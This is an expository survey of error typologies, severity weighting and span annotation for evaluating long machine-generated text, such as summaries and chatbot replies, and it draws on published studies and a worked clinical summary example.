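# Error typologies and severity weighting for long generated text

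## What an error annotation contains

In error annotation, a person or language model evaluates a text by marking each fault, assigning it to a category and usually grading its severity. The method comes from the translation industry. Researchers now apply it to the longer texts that language models write, such as summaries, multi-paragraph answers and reports on data. They use the resulting lists of errors to compare, diagnose and train models.

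The simpler alternative is to rate the text as a whole. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, call such ratings holistic and error-by-error evaluation analytic. Analytic evaluation takes more work than a quick holistic rating, but it shows an editor or developer what to repair.

A single rating is a poor fit for a long text because it combines different qualities into one grade, and the text can be accurate in one place, false in another and incomplete as a whole. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, for instance what a dish is and how to prepare it. For each question, they wrote about 15 pass-or-fail checks for the content of a complete answer. A model judge (a language model that evaluates text) compared each answer with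 the checks. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met 55.2% of them, partly met 11.5%, missed 29.2% and contradicted 4.1%. On average, that is roughly eight checks met and four or five missed per answer, and about one contradiction for every two answers.

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, object to whole-text ratings on similar grounds, because readers cannot tell from a rating why the text earned it or which passage is at fault. There is also some evidence that people agree more on specific faults. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had the same group of workers mark errors in answers to questions and, separately, choose the better of two answers. The workers agreed more on each kind of error than on the overall preference, and each task took about six minutes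 per question. The reference answers in that dataset are only about 65 words long, so the two tasks may not take equal time on longer texts.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test, in translation. It notes that any overall score already depends on faults the rater has noticed, whether or not the rater writes them down. Professional translators listed the errors in entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, and the resulting ranking differed sharply from the official one. One human translation into German rose from last of ten to third, behind only two other human translations. But a separate group of professionals, who only rated each passage from 0 to 6, produced almost the same order. The raters' expertise therefore probably explains much of the change, and listing errors is easier to justify as a way to diagnose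 faults than as a way to rank translations.

### The parts of an annotation

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, define the task formally. The annotator starts with four things:

- the text, as a sequence of units *y*₁ to *yₙ*;
- a set of categories;
- written guidelines;
- the source text, meaning the document, conversation or record that the text should reflect. There may be none, if the annotator is looking only at qualities internal to the text.

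The annotator returns a set of annotations of the form (*s*, *e*, *c*, *r*), where *s* and *e* are the start and end of the marked span, *c* is its category and *r* is an optional explanation. Many schemes add a severity grade, which gives the four usual parts: span, category, severity and explanation.

The **error span** is the text an annotator marks as wrong. Dou and colleagues told their workers to select the smallest span that contains the problem, down to a single word, because an analyst can later widen a span but not narrow it. In one of their examples, GPT-3 continued a news item about a rumoured Apple car and included "developing a Lincoln Navigator" among Apple's preparations. The annotation covers only the faulty words, with the category "commonsense" and the explanation that Apple would develop its own car, not one that already exists.

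Even specialists find it hard to agree on where an error starts and ends. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measures the overlap between human annotators' error spans in translations using F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and finds agreement of at most 0.51. Agreement is 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones.

The **category** comes from an error typology, a fixed list of error categories with definitions and rules for choosing between them. Dou and colleagues allow one category per span, so annotators mark a passage with two problems as two overlapping spans. Some faults have no natural span, so Wu and colleagues attach "incomplete information" to the whole answer and ask workers to mark the source sentences that contain what is missing.

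**Severity** is the part that schemes handle most differently. Dou and colleagues let the annotator choose among three levels, from almost no impact on quality to an error that nearly ruins the text. In *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020), by Huang, Cui and colleagues, the annotator names the type of error and the part of the sentence it affects, and a fixed table determines the level. In the translation task that Kasner and colleagues use, "major" and "minor" are the only two categories, so severity replaces type. The annotation form in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) records a span, one of four categories and an optional explanation, but no severity grade.

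The **explanation** lets a second reader check the first reader's judgement. Asking a model judge for explanations seems to do little for its accuracy. Kasner and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 84 texts that the researchers had annotated themselves. When they removed the request for reasons from the prompt, F1 against their own annotations changed only from 0.20 to 0.22 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.24 for DeepSeek. Removing the detailed guidelines had a larger effect, lowering F1 to 0.11 for Llama and 0.20 for DeepSeek.

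Some professional schemes also record why an error happened. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary for translation evaluators, lists three attributes of an error: its type, severity level and root cause.

### From annotation to score and reward

An annotation records the errors in a text and contains no overall verdict. Scoring is a separate step. In the process W3C describes, a person flags the errors, then software lists them, counts them by type and severity, and applies a scoring model, which is a set of parameters and formulas that converts the counts into a number. Each severity level typically has a severity weight, a number of penalty points. An evaluator can therefore change the weights and recalculate the score without anyone rereading the texts. Freitag and colleagues consider this a main advantage of the method, because the same error matters more in some uses of a translation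 than in others.

The score, or the annotations themselves, can then help to train a model, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Wu and colleagues describe the common arrangement, in which people first judge a sample of outputs, often by choosing the better of two. Developers use those judgements to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The text-generating model, called the policy, then writes answers to further prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-reward text more probable, while a penalty for moving too far from the original model helps to keep the output fluent. In the standard form, the whole answer receives a single number, so the algorithm has no direct indication of which sentence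 lowered it. Typed error spans can provide separate rewards for separate sentences and kinds of fault. With either form of reward, the policy improves only on what the reward measures, so if annotators never record missing information, the policy is not penalized for leaving it out.

Training can also use annotations without a numerical reward. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used automatic detectors to flag hallucinations (statements that the source text does not support) in summaries of hospital notes written by the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model revised its summaries in response, and the researchers trained it to prefer each revision to the original. Clinicians who did not know which system had produced each summary counted 29 hallucinations before this training and 15 after it.

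Unsupported medical conditions fell from eight to three, but statements that contradicted the record stayed at eight. These are small counts from one model. Still, a developer who saw only the total across categories would conclude that the summaries had become more faithful in general, when almost all of the improvement was in unsupported additions.

### The descent from MQM

Lommel and colleagues trace analytic evaluation to two lists of error types that translation companies adopted from the late 1990s onwards. The LISA QA Model, from the Localization Industry Standards Association, had 25 error types, and SAE J2450, a standard for automotive service manuals, had seven. Both graded errors by severity, so misspelling "receive" as "recieve" mattered less than dropping the word "not" from a critical instruction. Both also produced a quality score, normally a percentage. Companies then altered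 the lists to suit their own work, which made the scores no longer comparable. A translation that scored 99% under one version might score 93% under another.

A European Union project called QTLaunchPad developed Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. It published a hierarchy of issue types, 114 of them by October 2014, instead of another fixed list. Each user could assemble a metric from the hierarchy, as coarse or as fine as the job required. Companies with different metrics would still share definitions and could compare results where their metrics overlapped. Lommel and colleagues advised keeping each metric as simple as its purpose allowed, partly because evaluators find fine categories harder to tell apart than broad ones. According to Slator, a news outlet for the language industry, an MQM Council has since 2018 reworked a widely used subset of the scheme into MQM Core, with a longer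 version called MQM Full.

Huang and colleagues adapted the scheme to summaries in 2020 under the name PolyTope, and used it to compare ten systems on news articles. They kept MQM's division between accuracy (the relation to the source text) and fluency (the language itself), but changed what some of the categories mean. W3C defines an accurate translation as one with nothing added, deleted or changed beyond what the client has authorized, but a summary has to leave out most of the source. In PolyTope, an omission is a missing key point, and "addition" covers irrelevant material that the summary takes from the source. Both categories require the annotator to judge what is important, which a translation evaluator comparing two sentences seldom has to do.

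A year later, Dou and colleagues developed ten categories over several rounds of trial annotation instead of starting from MQM's hierarchy. They were guided by what ordinary readers noticed in paragraphs that continued a one-sentence news prompt. With so little source text, workers had to judge facts from their own knowledge. Two categories, "needs Google" and "technical jargon", mark places where a reader would need outside help rather than errors, and human-written news received more of these marks than the output of any model in the study. The full collection contains over 41,000 spans.

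Newer schemes tailor their categories to narrower tasks. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a typology for dialogue summaries, evaluators check each sentence of the summary for most types of error, and each turn of the conversation for content the summary missed. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* uses four categories for texts that describe structured data: incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading and other.

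### An example: summary X

Suppose that a language model has written a 200-word summary, X, of a clinic visit. The source text is the record of the visit, which states that the patient takes 15 mg of methotrexate, a drug for autoimmune disease, once a week and is allergic to penicillin. Most of X is accurate and readable, but a careful annotator would find the following faults.

| Error span in X | Category | Severity | Explanation |
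|---|---|---|---|
| "takes methotrexate 15 mg daily"; later, "continue methotrexate every day" | Contradicts the source text | Critical | The record gives the dose as once a week. |
| None | Omission | Major | The record lists a penicillin allergy; X does not. |
| "She will return in three months." (second occurrence) | Repetition | Minor | The same sentence appears earlier in X. |
| "after driving to the clinic" | Unsupported detail | Minor | The record does not cover how she travelled, and nothing depends on it. |
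| "is desirous of continuing treatment" | Style | Minor | "Wants to continue treatment" would be more natural. |

The first row contains two spans because X gives the wrong dose twice. Annotation rules differ on whether to count this as one error or two.

The critical grade reflects what could happen to a patient who followed the summary. In a September 2020 safety notice, *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, the UK medicines regulator counted 11 reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing since 2006 and warned that some overdoses had been fatal. *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* (London, Frasier and colleagues, 2026) describes a 68-year-old woman who made the same mistake with the same dose. After five daily doses, she developed painful mouth ulcers and spent four days in hospital. She recovered, but the report also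 cites a series of 19 patients who accidentally took methotrexate daily, three of whom died.

The grade for the allergy error is more open to dispute. "Major" is stipulated here, but omitting a whole sentence would be critical under Huang and colleagues' fixed table.

Errors like these occur in practice. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of software that drafts clinic notes from recorded conversations, cites earlier research in which omissions were the most common error. The balance depends on the tool and the task, though. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also processed video of simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, 36 through incorrect content and 10 through missing information. In one of the 36, the scribe recorded "nil known" for the allergies of a patient who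 was allergic to prawns. An annotator can mark the words of that false entry, but X has no words about allergies, so the annotator can find its fault only by going back to the record.

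## Choosing categories for errors of fact

Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, compared 15 published error typologies, ten from machine translation and the others from summarization and texts that describe data. The typologies each contained between 5 and 45 error types, but at the top level they found almost complete agreement on dividing content errors into omission, addition and substitution.

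Omissions, additions and substitutions differ in how an editor would fix them. An editor fixes an omission by adding something, an addition by removing something and a substitution by replacing something. In summary X, the editor would add the penicillin allergy, delete the drive to the clinic and replace "daily" with "once a week". Classifying errors by their repair also prevents double counting. A wrong dose counts as one substitution, rather than the omission of the right dose plus the addition of a wrong one, because a single replacement repairs it.

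Below the top level, there was much less agreement and a lot of repetition. Several typologies listed wrong names, numbers and negations separately under each main heading. Huidrom and Belz turned these into labels that an annotator can attach to any error, and did the same with severity. A wrong year, for example, becomes a substitution with the label "numerical". This change, along with merging some similar categories, cut a combined list of 40 types to 15. They had not yet tried the shorter list on any texts, so nobody knew how consistently annotators could apply it.

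### The FRANK typology

A developer learns little about what went wrong from the label "substitution". Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) proposed finer categories, which researchers still use, in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. These categories separate errors within one statement, errors in how statements connect, and content that a reader cannot verify against the source text.

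The examples all refer to one short source text. It reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists had sequenced the virus's DNA, identified possible vaccines and then run successful trials. The text also reports that a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready in the year of writing, although trials had started.

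| Level | Category | What is wrong | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a statement | Relation | What happened | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Within a statement | Entity | Who or what took part | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Within a statement | Circumstance | When, where or how | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
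| Between statements | Coreference | What a pronoun or similar word refers to | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", with no earlier mention of who "they" are |
| Between statements | Discourse link | Order, cause or another connection | Scientists "show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus" |
| Not verifiable | Out of article | The source does not contain it | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
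| Not verifiable | Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Crowdworkers applied these categories to 2,250 machine-written news summaries and labeled only about 1% of errors "other". That is good coverage, but the "out of article" category makes it easier to achieve because it covers unsupported content on any subject.

The mix of errors depended on the kind of summary. The most common were entity and coreference errors in summaries averaging three sentences, and out-of-article and entity errors in one-sentence summaries. A one-sentence summary can't contain errors between sentences, so tests on short outputs reveal little about such errors, which matter in long outputs. The stronger models in the study mainly made fewer errors within statements, so errors between statements made up a larger share of those that remained.

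Errors between statements are also hard to detect automatically. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) tested three automatic checkers on the same annotations, and they generally did worst on this group. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) used models to insert errors from the FRANK categories, except grammar, into accurate texts, then asked eight models, including GPT-5 and o3, to name the errors. None named more than 27% of the discourse-link errors correctly. GPT-4o named 3% of them correctly, compared with 80% of relation errors. A model that detected a reversed cause but called it a relation error received no credit, so these figures probably understate how many errors the models detected.

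### Contradicted, unsupported and false statements

People use "hallucination" for statements that contradict the source text, statements that the source text does not support, and statements that are false about the world. Only the first two depend on the source. The table shows how a statement in a summary of the clinic visit can fit one of these meanings but not another.

| Relation to the record | True about the world | False about the world |
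|---|---|---|
| Supported | The summary gives the weekly dose, as the record does. | The record contains a mistake and the summary repeats it. |
| Unsupported | The summary adds that methotrexate also treats some cancers. | The summary adds that methotrexate is an antibiotic. |
| Contradicted | The record contains a mistake and the summary corrects it. | The summary gives the weekly dose as daily. |

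Huidrom and Belz consider truth about the world irrelevant when the input determines what the output should contain. This makes sense for translation, where the translator isn't supposed to correct the original. A reader of a clinical summary may care both whether the source supports a statement and whether the statement is true, in which case the annotation form needs a question for each.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give formal definitions for most of these cases. Let *D* be the source document, *E* general knowledge about the world and *s* a sentence of the summary. *D* ⊨ *s* means that *s* follows logically from *D*, and ¬*s* means that *s* is false. The main classes are then:

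- supported: *D* ⊨ *s*;
- contradicting: *D* ⊨ ¬*s*;
- out-dependent: *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* and *E* together entail *s*;
- fabricated: *D* entails neither *s* nor ¬*s*, and adding *E* does not establish *s* either.

The definitions assume that *D* and *E* never conflict, so they don't allow for mistakes in the source. "Fabricated" also covers both statements that are demonstrably false and statements that nobody can check, such as how the patient travelled to the clinic.

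Unsupported statements are now much more common than contradictions, at least in news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries from the AI features of three web browsers and had a language model check every sentence against the article. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% were unverifiable. The researchers also read 90 of the summaries themselves and found mostly loose wording and added background, with few outright inventions.

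### True additions and plausible inferences

True statements that are missing from the source are hard for any typology to classify. One article in the dataset of Ding and colleagues says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary of it says that Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. This is correct, but an annotator has to know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. The claim is an error under FRANK's rule that a summary may contain only what a reader can deduce from the article. *TofuEval* (2024), a typology for dialogue summaries, makes an exception for everyday common sense, but a golfing custom is common sense only to people who follow golf. The "out-dependent" category at least lets analysts find such cases, and annotators had to cite a web page to use it.

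The choice of categories has a large effect on measured error rates. Of the 2,044 sentences that Ding and colleagues annotated, 9% were out-dependent. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were contradicting or fabricated, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Its error rate is about 6% or 22%, depending on whether the evaluator counts the second group as errors.

Counting true additions as errors can reverse a ranking. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used automatic fact-checkers to compare human summaries with those of five models on five datasets. When the checkers could consult only the source, human-written summaries of scientific papers for general readers scored 0.689, below the model average of 0.741. When the checkers could also search the web, the human summaries scored higher, as they did on the other four datasets under both rules. This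 is probably because people writing for the public add accurate background. The instructions for the scientific summaries invited such explanations, while those for the other four datasets prohibited outside information. Whether a true addition is an error therefore depends on the task, and the annotation guidelines should specify this before marking begins.

Sometimes even the reference summaries break the rule. XSum, the source of FRANK's one-sentence summaries, uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest as the source text. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the first sentence places a cycling championship in Paris, but the remaining text never mentions the city. A model trained on such pairs learns to add details the source text lacks. This may help explain why 92% of the XSum summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues examined contained a factual error.

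Plausible inferences are harder still, because checking a source often doesn't settle whether they are true. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) describes a chat in which Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". He probably is, but neither of them says so. Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference. Such inferences accounted for about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and another language model, Alpaca, but only 1% of those by BART, an older and smaller model. One linguist on the team assigned all the categories, so the exact share is uncertain, but the difference is large.

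Existing categories do not fit this behaviour well. *TofuEval* uses "reasoning error" for a wrong inference and "extrinsic information" for an inference based on evidence outside the source. "Their son" is probably right, and the conversation contains weak evidence for it. A separate category lets each user decide how much such guesses matter. A guess about family ties is usually harmless, but Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar is far more consequential.

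Model judges are a poor safeguard here. The models that Ding and colleagues tested missed most of the out-dependent sentences, usually classing them as supported. The models may have relied on facts from their training without checking whether the document contained them.

### Extra categories for dialogue

A conversation has speakers, an order of turns and no narrator, and a summary can get any of these wrong. *DIAL-SUMMER* has ten error types. Five concern the content of a turn:

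- linking the wrong items together;
- changing the meaning;
- inventing something a speaker said;
- adding an outside explanation;
- leaving out a detail.

The other five concern the conversation as a whole. One of them is missing a turn entirely. The remaining four are easiest to see in an example, where a person asks an assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe:

- **Wrong turn sequence.** The summary reports the last two turns in reverse order.
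- **Speaker misattribution.** The summary says that the assistant found the recipe "very yummy", when the person said so.
- **Speaker identity bias.** The summary calls the person "she", although the conversation gives no indication of gender.
- **Viewpoint distortion.** The summary states that the assistant began looking up a recipe. The conversation shows only that the assistant said it was doing so.

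FRANK already covers some of these errors, with a wrong speaker classed as an entity error and a wrong order as a discourse-link error. A separate speaker category is still useful because reference errors have changed. Ferracane and colleagues found that 95% of BART's reference errors were unclear or wrong pronouns and similar references, whereas 58% of the two language models' reference errors credited a statement or fact to the wrong person.

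Viewpoint distortion is the main addition. It appeared in 20.8% of the 192 summaries in the *DIAL-SUMMER* dataset, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. It hardly matters in casual chat, but it matters in a summary of a call to a bank, where changing "the customer said she had paid the bill" to "the customer paid the bill" records a claim as a fact.

The same study tested whether a better list of categories helps model judges find errors. Four judges received the same summaries with four definitions of hallucination in the prompt. The basic definition mentioned only contradictions and new information, and the other three listed the categories of a published typology. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries, in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty summaries and on sound ones, so guessing would score about 50.

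| Judge | Basic definition | *TofuEval* | FineSurE | *DIAL-SUMMER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.4 | 63.8 | 57.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.1 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 63.3 |

Claude and Qwen scored about three points higher with the dialogue categories than with the basic definition, and GPT-5 scored one point higher, while Llama scored lower. When the judges had to identify the faulty sentences, all four did best with the dialogue categories, but none exceeded 64%. The human annotators had used those categories to label the summaries, which gave that prompt an advantage. The experiment therefore supports giving a judge the definitions its annotators used more strongly than it supports choosing one typology over another.

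### When a finer category is worth having

Finer categories are harder for annotators to tell apart and leave fewer errors in each category. A category should therefore be split only when the resulting types of error call for different decisions. Contradictions and unsupported additions do, because an editor corrects a contradiction but deletes or verifies an unsupported addition. Wrong dates and wrong places usually call for the same decision, so they can share a category. If two kinds of error differ only in the harm they do, a severity grade records the difference more directly.

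Annotators must also be able to apply the distinction. In the study by Pagnoni and colleagues, agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the category was only 0.39. Yet agreement between the majority verdict and an expert's was 0.86 on a small sample, compared with 0.65 in earlier work without these categories. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the typology. Their annotators also had to pass a qualification test and regular checks, which may explain some of it. Still, a list of specific faults may help people notice errors even when they disagree about what to call them.

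Overlapping definitions make disagreement more likely. *DIAL-SUMMER* criticizes the "contradiction" category in *TofuEval* for this overlap, since a sentence with the wrong person or tense also contradicts the source. The "changed meaning" category in *DIAL-SUMMER* has a similar weakness, because it includes exaggeration, misread idioms and any other change to what a speaker said. All four judges scored between 48% and 55% on it, which is close to guessing.

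Rarity alone is a weak reason to drop a category. Speaker identity bias never occurred in those 192 summaries, but the speakers were called only "Human" and "Assistant", so the model had little reason to assign them a gender. The researchers kept the category because they had seen the error in other datasets.

Fine-grained categories can also be useful in training data, even if nobody reports them. Bai and colleagues trained one checker on errors labelled by type and another on the same examples labelled only as hallucinated or correct. The typed checker did better, including on six outside benchmarks that require only a yes-or-no answer. The size of the benefit on real text is less clear. On artificial errors that the team created, the typed checker scored 92% and the best prompted model 65%, but on FRANK's real summaries it scored 77.2% against 76.5% for GPT-5.

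Merging the checker's answers into four broad groups raised its score on the artificial errors from 92% to 95%, so some of its mistakes only confused types within the same group. This is a reason to annotate in more detail than the final report needs, because software can combine categories later, but splitting one means going back to the texts.

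## Choosing categories for coherence, relevance and style

Annotators disagree more often about errors of coherence, relevance and style than about factual errors. They can check a fact against the source text or the world, but whether repetition, a digression or a person mentioned without introduction is a fault depends on the rest of the text and on what the reader needs.

### Faults that ordinary readers notice

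Dou and colleagues developed the ten categories, known as SCARECROW. Ten trained crowd workers read each of about 1,300 paragraphs, most of them machine-written continuations of a news sentence. The last column gives the average number of marks in 50 paragraphs by GPT-3. Several marks can refer to the same fault, because ten people read each paragraph. The grammar figure leaves out the mildest cases.

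| Group | Category | What the annotator marks | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Off-prompt | Text that is unrelated to the opening sentence or contradicts it | 167 |
| Language | Grammar and usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words | 126 |
| Language | Redundant | Repeated words or ideas | 115 |
| Language | Incoherent | Confusing text that fits no other category | 97 |
| Language | Self-contradiction | A conflict with an earlier part of the text | 61 |
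| Factual | Commonsense | A breach of everyday knowledge | 39 |
| Factual | Encyclopedic | A claim the annotator knows to be false | 14 |
| Factual | Bad math | A mistake in arithmetic or conversion | 9 |
| Reader | Needs Google | A claim the reader would have to look up | 483 |
| Reader | Technical jargon | A term that requires expertise | 101 |

Some of these boundaries depend on what the annotator knows. Workers were not allowed to look anything up, so someone who knew the subject would label a false claim "encyclopedic", while others would label it "needs Google".

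Other category boundaries separate errors with different causes. When GPT-3 chose from a wider range of possible next words, it repeated itself less but went off topic more often. A single category for both errors would have hidden this trade-off.

People asked to find errors mark some that aren't real, even in good writing. One of the researchers rechecked 160 marked errors, half of them in human-written news and half in text from the GPT-3 settings that had produced the fewest errors. From this sample, the team estimated that 48% of the errors marked in the GPT-3 text were real, compared with 9% in the human text. False marks are therefore likely to make up a larger share of all marks as models improve.

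### Coherence in long summaries

*SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) covers machine-written summaries of books and films, most 35 to 40 sentences long. Its typology has four coherence categories: a character who is not introduced, a missing reference to an event or object, an abrupt scene change, and an inconsistency. Three language categories cover repetition, ungrammatical or nonsensical text, and unclear pronouns. Three experts and 11 crowd workers marked about 9,600 spans in 160 summaries.

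Unintroduced characters were the most common coherence error, followed by scene changes and missing references. In a summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, for example, Miss Manette is about to leave for France in one paragraph, and the next opens in a courtroom where a Mr. Darnay, whom the summary has not mentioned before, is on trial.

These three errors almost never occurred in the stories GPT-3 generated, whose main fault was repetition. A summary takes its characters and events from a much longer text, so it can easily omit the passage that introduced them. Categories developed for one kind of writing may therefore miss the main faults of another.

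In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books. The books were too long for the model to read at once, so the team split them into passages and tried two methods. In incremental updating, the model revises one running summary as it works through the book. In hierarchical merging, it summarizes each passage separately and then combines the summaries.

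Four proofreaders read the results without seeing the books. They marked whatever confused them and wrote a question about it. The researchers then sorted the 1,193 marks into eight categories. The table shows errors per 100 sentences.

| Category | Typical question from a reader | Incremental | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | Who is this mysterious man? | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | They set out to find her, so what happened to her? | 4.3 | 2.3 |
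| Causal omission | Why would she know about the investigation? | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | Why has the story moved to another character? | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | Why am I reading this twice? | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | Why does this chase matter? | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | How can a mother marry her son? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | Why "despite her love", if love is why she is heartbroken? | 0.8 | 0.7 |

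The first three categories cover people or events that a summary mentions but doesn't explain enough. A reader can notice and mark these gaps, unlike the missing allergy in summary X.

Hierarchical merging produced fewer than half as many errors as incremental updating, but the proofreaders preferred its summaries in only 54% of comparisons, against 44% for the incremental ones. The incremental summaries contained more detail, and some readers were willing to accept more confusion to get it.

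### Long answers and chat

HaluQuestQA, a dataset by Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), covers answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Specialists in seven fields, three per field, compared a popular human answer with one by GPT-4 for each of 698 questions. The answers averaged about 100 words, and the specialists marked about 1,800 spans in five categories:

- a false assumption in the question;
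- a factual error;
- irrelevant material;
- incompleteness;
- an example, analogy or link, which the specialist judges helpful or unhelpful.

The first category covers false assumptions made by the person asking, which appeared in about 40% of the questions on technology and economics. Specialists also noted whether either answer corrected the assumption. Answers scored worst on completeness and on the usefulness of their examples and links.

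For chat, the natural unit is the turn, or single message. *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) classifies 17 types of error by how much of the conversation an annotator must consider and by whether the form or the content is wrong.

| What the annotator considers | Wrong form | Wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| The turn alone | Uninterpretable; ungrammatical | Meaningless combination of words; wrong information |
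| The user's last message | Ignores a question, request, proposal or greeting | Ignores what the user expected |
| The conversation so far | Unclear intention; unexplained change of topic; missing information | Contradicts itself; contradicts the user; repeats itself |
| Society | Offensive | Lacks common sense |

A chatbot that replies "I like sports" to "What do you eat?" gets the form wrong, because the reply doesn't answer the question. "Yes" does answer "Do you have favorite sweets?", but the user presumably wanted to know which ones.

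Two experts and ten crowd workers labelled 599 faulty turns from Japanese chatbots with this scheme and two older ones. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.57 with the new scheme, 0.36 with categories derived from researchers' comments and 0.19 with categories derived from a theory of human conversation. The crowd workers' results followed the same order. Some disagreement about conversational faults therefore comes from poorly designed categories rather than differences between readers.

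Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, drew on that scheme for ABC-Eval, which consists of 16 yes-or-no questions about each chatbot turn. Ten concern faults:

- being hard to interpret or antisocial;
- lacking empathy;
- contradicting common sense, known facts, the chatbot's own earlier turns or the user's;
- repeating information, ignoring the user or being irrelevant.

The other six record behaviour that may be welcome or neutral, such as showing empathy, asking a follow-up question or changing the subject. Paid annotators applied the questions to 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging 30 turns each. Yes-or-no labels make it easy to calculate how often a chatbot does something, but they do not show which words are at fault.

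### Four boundary cases

A sentence can be true but unneeded. If the record mentioned that the patient drove to the clinic, that detail in summary X would be accurate but useless to a doctor. Sachdeva and colleagues count material as irrelevant if the answer would be just as good without it. Their example is an explanation of ocular migraines that begins "My wife gets these."

Repeated sentences and unsupported details often meet this test too, so the guidelines need an order of priority. A sensible order is to check for factual errors first, then repetition, then relevance. Repetition should come before relevance because an annotator could otherwise mark both copies of a useful sentence as removable.

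Readers differ in how much background they want. A summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd* states that Gabriel's reputation as a shepherd makes it hard for him to find work, and one of three annotators wanted to know why. Goyal and colleagues found that crowd workers agreed much less about missing references (0.10 on a scale similar to kappa) than about unintroduced characters (0.69). Experts also agreed much less about missing references.

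The guidelines should therefore describe the intended reader, such as a doctor who has never met the patient. Annotators should mark missing background only if that reader needs it to follow or act on the text. A second person can then check each mark. In a study by Chang and colleagues, proofreaders who were shown one another's marks and questions agreed that the passage was confusing in about 80% of cases.

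Suppose X gives the methotrexate dose as weekly in one paragraph and daily in another. *SNaC* would class this contradiction as a coherence error. But if the source shows which statement is wrong, as the record does here, the annotator should mark that statement as a factual error and link it to the other one. If there is no source, or it doesn't settle the matter, the annotator should mark an inconsistency.

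Sometimes two statements only seem to conflict. One answer in HaluQuestQA states that a collision involves no loss of energy and then that it involves a loss of kinetic energy. Both can be true, because kinetic energy turns into heat and sound. The specialist marked the answer as incomplete because it didn't make this distinction clear, which is reasonable because adding an explanation would fix the problem.

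In all these cases, the annotator should record both passages so that a second reader can check the conflict. *FALTE* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) describes an annotation tool that lets researchers require two spans for categories such as contradiction and repetition.

A wordy style can hide a correct answer. Suppose a response gives the correct weekly dose in the middle of a 70-word sentence about the history of the prescription. Nothing is false or missing. HaluQuestQA has no category for this problem, although its specialists often mentioned clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding when explaining which answer they preferred.

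A practical test is to have someone read the passage once and then state the dose. If the reader cannot find it or gets it wrong, the passage has a clarity fault, which can matter as much as a missing fact. If the reader finds it easily, the wordiness is only a matter of style.

### Whether style categories only record taste

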